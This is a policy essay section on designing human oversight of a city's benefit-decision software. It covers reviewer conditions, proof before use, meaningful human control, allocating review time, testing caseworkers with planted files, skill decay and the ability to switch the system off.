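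## Designing a system that people can oversee and influence

Amsterdam could easily drop Smart Check because it still had caseworkers who knew the job. A city that wants to be able to do the same has to arrange for it before signing a contract. It can draw on several published sets of principles, which differ mainly in who has to meet their requirements.

### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this if, and only if, they have:

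- causal power, the means to change what the system does or the effects it has;
- epistemic access, enough information to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which someone exhausted or numbed by a dull task may lack;
- fitting intentions, a wish to do the job properly.

The EDPS adopted these conditions in 2025 but replaced self-control with agency, meaning that reviewers must be able to override the system when appropriate without fearing their employer's reaction. This shifts attention from the reviewer's concentration to the employer's behaviour, but a good design has to address both. A Polish adviser lacked agency, no matter how alert she was, because her manager prohibited overrides. A caseworker who is free to disagree with the system may still lack self-control by his sixtieth file of the day.

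In the running example, the caseworker needs a working override, the woman's dismissal letter, the time and freedom to act on it, and a wish to get her case right. A manager who counts closed files gives him a reason to hurry. Sterz and colleagues add that requiring a report on every override may make reviewers more attentive, but may also stop them from overriding. The city could make confirming a refusal as much work as overriding it by asking the caseworker for two sentences of reasons in either case.

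On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. A caseworker who had no way of knowing about the dismissal is therefore not responsible for the refusal, and the city shouldn't make him answer for it.

Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough to meet each condition. They leave words such as "sufficient" vague on purpose, because different systems need different safeguards. They also reached the conditions by argument, so a city that meets all four still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work, adds that satisfying jobs make good intentions more likely. The city could, for example, tell caseworkers what happened to the people whose refusals they overturned.

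### What the deployer should prove first

A reviewer can meet all four conditions while checking a system that the city should never have bought. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they let agencies adopt flawed software as long as a human oversees it, although most research finds that people do this badly.

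Green would require the agency to publish a report that justifies the software and shows by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan before the agency could use the software. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before using the technology.

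Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the human role he recommends depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the software has proved. Comparing an applicant's wages with a legal limit takes little discretion, so well-tested software could do most of the work. Deciding whether a family's hardship justifies an exception takes a lot of discretion, and a human should decide alone if the software is also unreliable. When the two considerations conflict, humans should decide by default and use software only if experiments show that it helps them. They conflict for the city's benefit, because the rule is simple but the software relies on records that are sometimes out of date.

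These experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and continue with caseworkers. The experiments may need more cases than a city expects. If review reduces wrong decisions from 5% to 3.7%, the city would need about 4,000 decisions with review and 4,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would also have to know the right answer to each. A trial can be much smaller if the researchers include many files they know to be wrong.

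Green's approach puts the burden of proof on new software but not on the procedure it would replace. When Amsterdam stopped its pilot, it returned to caseworkers it had found to be biased. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping things as they are, but a council that has just voted against one plan may not have another. It would be fairer to test caseworkers working without the software on the same files and publish both sets of results.

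### Whose reasons the system follows

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) sets out its best-known version, developed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under this version, a system must track the relevant moral reasons of humans, much as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature and ignores the humidity. The system's behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who properly understands it, both technically and morally.

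The city can test tracking by taking the woman's application, changing only the fact that she has lost her job, and checking whether the recommendation changes. The recommendation will stay the same, because the software relies on the tax record. If officials repeated this with 50 files, changing one fact that should matter and then one that shouldn't, such as the spelling of a name, they would learn a lot about what the software responds to.

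It is less clear whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the reasons closest to it perfectly but miss more distant ones. The city's software follows its programmers' ranking of records exactly, but the legislature wanted to support people without an income. The paper also discusses the view that a system must respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. On that view, Robodebt would not have been under meaningful control, however well it served the government's savings target.

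To meet the tracing condition, the city must be able to name the official who ranked tax records above applicants' statements. That official must have known that the records can be out of date and understood how this would affect people who had just lost a job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, and that designers should define the situations in which the system may morally operate. For example, the city could forbid using it for anyone who reports losing a job in the past six months.

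Critics call meaningful human control ill-defined, with some justification, because a department could satisfy it on paper by choosing whose reasons to follow. But the concept has an advantage over a list of conditions for reviewers because it covers the rule as well as the individual case.

These principles cover officials and designers more than applicants. Green's public approval gives citizens some say, but an applicant also needs influence over her own case. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played developers, users or the people affected by a system. Every group felt powerless and assumed that the others had more control, although all had received the same information. A role-play is weak evidence about real offices, but this one illustrates why designers should specify who can change what.

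### Where to spend 1,500 hours

Suppose the city has 1,500 hours a year to review its 10,000 applications. Caseworkers would have nine minutes for each if they checked them all, but 45 minutes if they checked only the 2,000 for which the software's results are least certain, which is enough time to read the documents and call the applicant.

Suppose those 2,000 cases contain 350 of the 500 errors, and that caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and override 5% of the correct ones. They would miss 140 errors and add about 83. Another 150 errors are in cases that nobody reviews, so about 373 wrong decisions would remain. Even if caseworkers could achieve the same rates in nine minutes per case, reviewing every case would leave 675 wrong decisions, most of them caused by overriding correct recommendations.

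This plan works only if the software tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. If its uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, the 2,000 cases would be a random sample with about 100 errors, and 535 wrong decisions would remain after review, compared with 500 without it. At these rates, review helps only if the reviewed cases contain at least 154 of the 500 errors.

The share of cases that a score threshold sends to reviewers can depend heavily on how the model is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Measured against human coders' labels, the set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer would have sent 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. In the city,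 that would mean anywhere from 90 to 4,100 cases. At the upper end, caseworkers would have 22 minutes for each case instead of 45.

With Yorke's default set-up, the rule flagged 36% of answers, and its figures imply that these included about 65% of those that differed from the human labels. The city's assumption that 20% of cases contain 70% of the errors is more optimistic. The experiment used one model, one task and no actual reviewers. The lowest figure may also be misleading, because the score could come from a point before the model had reached its answer.

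Confident errors are a more serious problem for this plan. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, but the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of them, but agreement between versions of one model is poor evidence that the label is right. The woman's case could easily be one of these errors, since her tax record is complete and clearly shows wages. To find such errors, the city has to re-examine a random sample of the software's high-confidence cases.

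### Software that can grant but not refuse

Sending only uncertain cases to caseworkers would also require a law that allows solely automated refusals, because the software would refuse many applicants without anyone reading their files. The city could instead let the software grant benefits on its own but require a caseworker to decide every case it recommends refusing. With 2,500 such cases, caseworkers would have 36 minutes for each.

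The table applies a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5% to every plan. It assumes that the 2,000 uncertain cases are 500 recommended refusals and 1,500 recommended grants, with 175 errors in each group. Some totals differ by one because of rounding.

| What caseworkers review | Minutes per case | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful grants left | Wrong decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
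| Nothing | – | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| All 10,000 applications | 9 | 463 | 213 | 675 |
| The 2,000 least certain cases | 45 | 211 | 161 | 373 |
| All 2,500 recommended refusals | 36 | 100 | 363 | 463 |

Reviewing the uncertain cases gives the fewest wrong decisions, but reviewing the refusals results in fewer than half as many people being wrongly refused money. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, reviewing refusals is clearly better.

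A grant also has legal effects, so the city may still need legal authority to automate it. But an applicant who gets everything she asked for has little to contest, and German law makes an exception for insurance decisions that fully meet the person's request. The city should treat a payment smaller than the applicant claimed as a refusal. Otherwise, the software could cut benefits without anyone checking.

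The obvious drawback is 363 wrongful grants. These can also hurt applicants if the city demands the money back after they have spent it. The city could promise not to recover payments made through its own mistakes, and check a sample of grants for fraud.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

All these figures depend on how many errors caseworkers catch. The city can't learn this from their daily work because it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. Airports solve this problem with Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, software adds fake weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they found or missed them.

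The city could mix 100 invented applications with known wrongful refusals into the caseworkers' queue and remove them before any letters go out. If caseworkers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 50%. The plans above are based on a 60% catch rate, so the city would have to revise them. Reviewing every refusal would then leave 150 wrongful refusals instead of 100. A test with 20 files would be much less precise. Catching 8 of them would also give an estimate of 40%, but the interval would run from about 20% to 60%.

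Caseworkers also need to be tested on files where the recommendation is right. If they override 10 of 200 such files, the false override rate is 5%, with an uncertainty interval of about 3% to 9%. This range matters because most recommendations are correct. Under the plan for uncertain cases, between about 340 and 440 errors would remain, depending on the true rate.

Too many test files with planted errors would make reviewers look better than they normally are, because people find more errors when errors are common. Adding these 300 files to 2,500 recommended refusals would raise the share of wrong ones from 10% to 12.5%, which is probably tolerable. Test files also contain only mistakes that somebody thought of, so the city could base some of them on successful appeals and ask benefit recipients to suggest others. It should tell caseworkers that it runs these tests, and use the results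 for training and staffing before it considers using them for discipline.

Override rates are easier to collect but can't replace such a test. Suppose two caseworkers each review 2,500 recommended refusals, 250 of them wrong, and both override 10.5%. One catches 60% of the errors and overrides 5% of the correct recommendations, leaving about 213 wrong decisions. The other overrides files at random, leaving about 460 wrong decisions. If a manager required everyone to override at least 10%, both would meet the requirement. Green reports that several guidance documents treat frequent agreement with software as a sign that nobody is really deciding, which could encourage such a target.

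The EDPS also suggests having two people judge an important case without seeing each other's answers. The effect depends on how the office combines their answers. If each person catches 60% of wrongful refusals and their mistakes are independent, letting either one stop a refusal would stop 84% of the wrongful ones but also about 10% of the correct ones. Requiring both to object would stop only 36% of the wrongful ones. Their mistakes won't be independent if they read the same outdated record, and each will have half as much time for the case.

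### Keeping the ability to stop

A council can credibly threaten to switch off the software only if people can take over the work immediately. At 30 minutes per application, deciding all 10,000 by hand takes 5,000 hours a year. The city has 1,500 staff hours, enough for 3,000 applications, so almost 600 more people would be waiting at the end of each month. Covering the other 3,500 hours would take about two more full-time caseworkers. The city could employ them in other departments on the understanding that they would return if the software were switched off, or it could arrange to borrow staff from a neighbouring city.

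Those people also have to know how to do the job. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which relying on AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

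Critics such as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued that something else may have caused the drop. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the centres had it. A change in patients or workload could explain this, but so could doctors becoming less attentive. It would be more convincing to randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, and then test them all without it.

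Research on other occupations suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator without their usual automation. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of their position and deciding what to do next. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) described an accounting firm where staff had come to depend on software and lost skills, and neither they nor their managers noticed. Caseworkers in a benefit office could likewise remember the forms but no longer notice what is missing from a file.

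The remedy is to keep caseworkers practising. Deciding 200 randomly chosen applications a year before seeing the software's recommendation would take them about 100 hours. The city could also use these decisions to look for cases where the software was confident but wrong. Nobody has established how much practice caseworkers need, so the city should check whether their performance on the test files declines over the years.

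A supplier can also make a system hard to leave. In 2019, England's High Court found that errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could make money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office had prosecuted many branch managers over such shortfalls. In 2025 it still relied on a later version of Horizon because its plans for a replacement had been long delayed. A benefit office has more leverage before it signs a contract. It can insist on getting its case files, rules and logs in a format other software can read, the ability to change rules such as how records are ranked, and the supplier's help for several months after the contract ends. It should then rehearse leaving, for example by working without the software for one week a year.

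Software normally stays in use until somebody finds the time and courage to end it. If permission to use it expires after two years, the council has to vote to keep it and can ask to see the test results first. Colorado passed the first general law setting expiry dates for government agencies in 1976. Many US states copied it, but some later gave it up because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed an agency. An expiry date also does little without fallback staff, because a council that expects thousands of applicants to go unpaid will renew almost anything.

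### A design for the city

For this benefit, the best plan is probably to let the software grant applications but not refuse them. Caseworkers could spend 1,250 of the 1,500 hours on the 2,500 recommended refusals, or 30 minutes each. They could spend another 150 hours on the 300 test files and the remaining 100 hours deciding 200 applications from scratch.

Before confirming a refusal, the caseworker would tell the applicant which fact had decided the case and ask whether that fact was correct. In the woman's case, one phone call would reveal the mistake. If he couldn't reach her, the refusal letter would name the tax record as the source and give a number to call. She would still be able to appeal.

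One named official would be responsible for the ranking of records and have the power to change it. That official would receive the reasons for every override and successful appeal, and would have to answer within a month if a panel of benefit recipients asked for a change. The panel would also see the test results before the council voted on renewal.

The city should decide in advance which results would make it stop using the system. Yorke notes that the EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend a system under certain conditions of risk. The city could add its own conditions, such as a catch rate below 40% or an error rate above 10% in the applications decided from scratch. With only 200 of these applications, the city would notice if errors doubled but could easily miss a rise from 5% to 6%.

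The table shows how the city could check each principle, and how much evidence there is that following it improves decisions or protects applicants.

| Principle | What shows that the city meets it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Overrides in test files change the result | Strong that review fails without it; it isn't enough alone |
| Information | Caseworkers see documents that the software didn't use, and catch more errors with them | Moderate: Allegheny County's call workers caught some errors, but extra facts misled some judges |
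| Agency and self-control | Caseworkers have time, face no penalty for honest overrides, and do as well late in the day as early | Moderate on time pressure and fear; weak on which remedies work |
| Fitting intentions | Overrides don't favour any group, and managers don't reward speed alone | Moderate that reviewers' aims affect results; weak on how to change them |
| Proof before use | A published trial compares caseworkers with and without the software | Strong that untested oversight often fails; weak that requiring proof prevents harm |
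| Response to human reasons | Changing only a relevant fact changes the recommendation | Mainly philosophical, though the test itself is direct |
| Traceable responsibility | A named official understands the rule and can change it | Mainly philosophical |
| Review of uncertain cases | A random sample finds few errors among the cases nobody reviewed | Weak: one experiment found very different results for similar set-ups |
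| No refusal by software alone | A caseworker has examined every refusal, and a sample finds few wrongful ones | Weak: the advantage rests on assumed rates |
| Reversibility | The office works without the software for a week and keeps up with applications | Moderate that skills can fade; weak on how much practice prevents it |
| Expiry date | The software stops unless the council votes to renew it | Weak: similar laws for government agencies seldom closed one |
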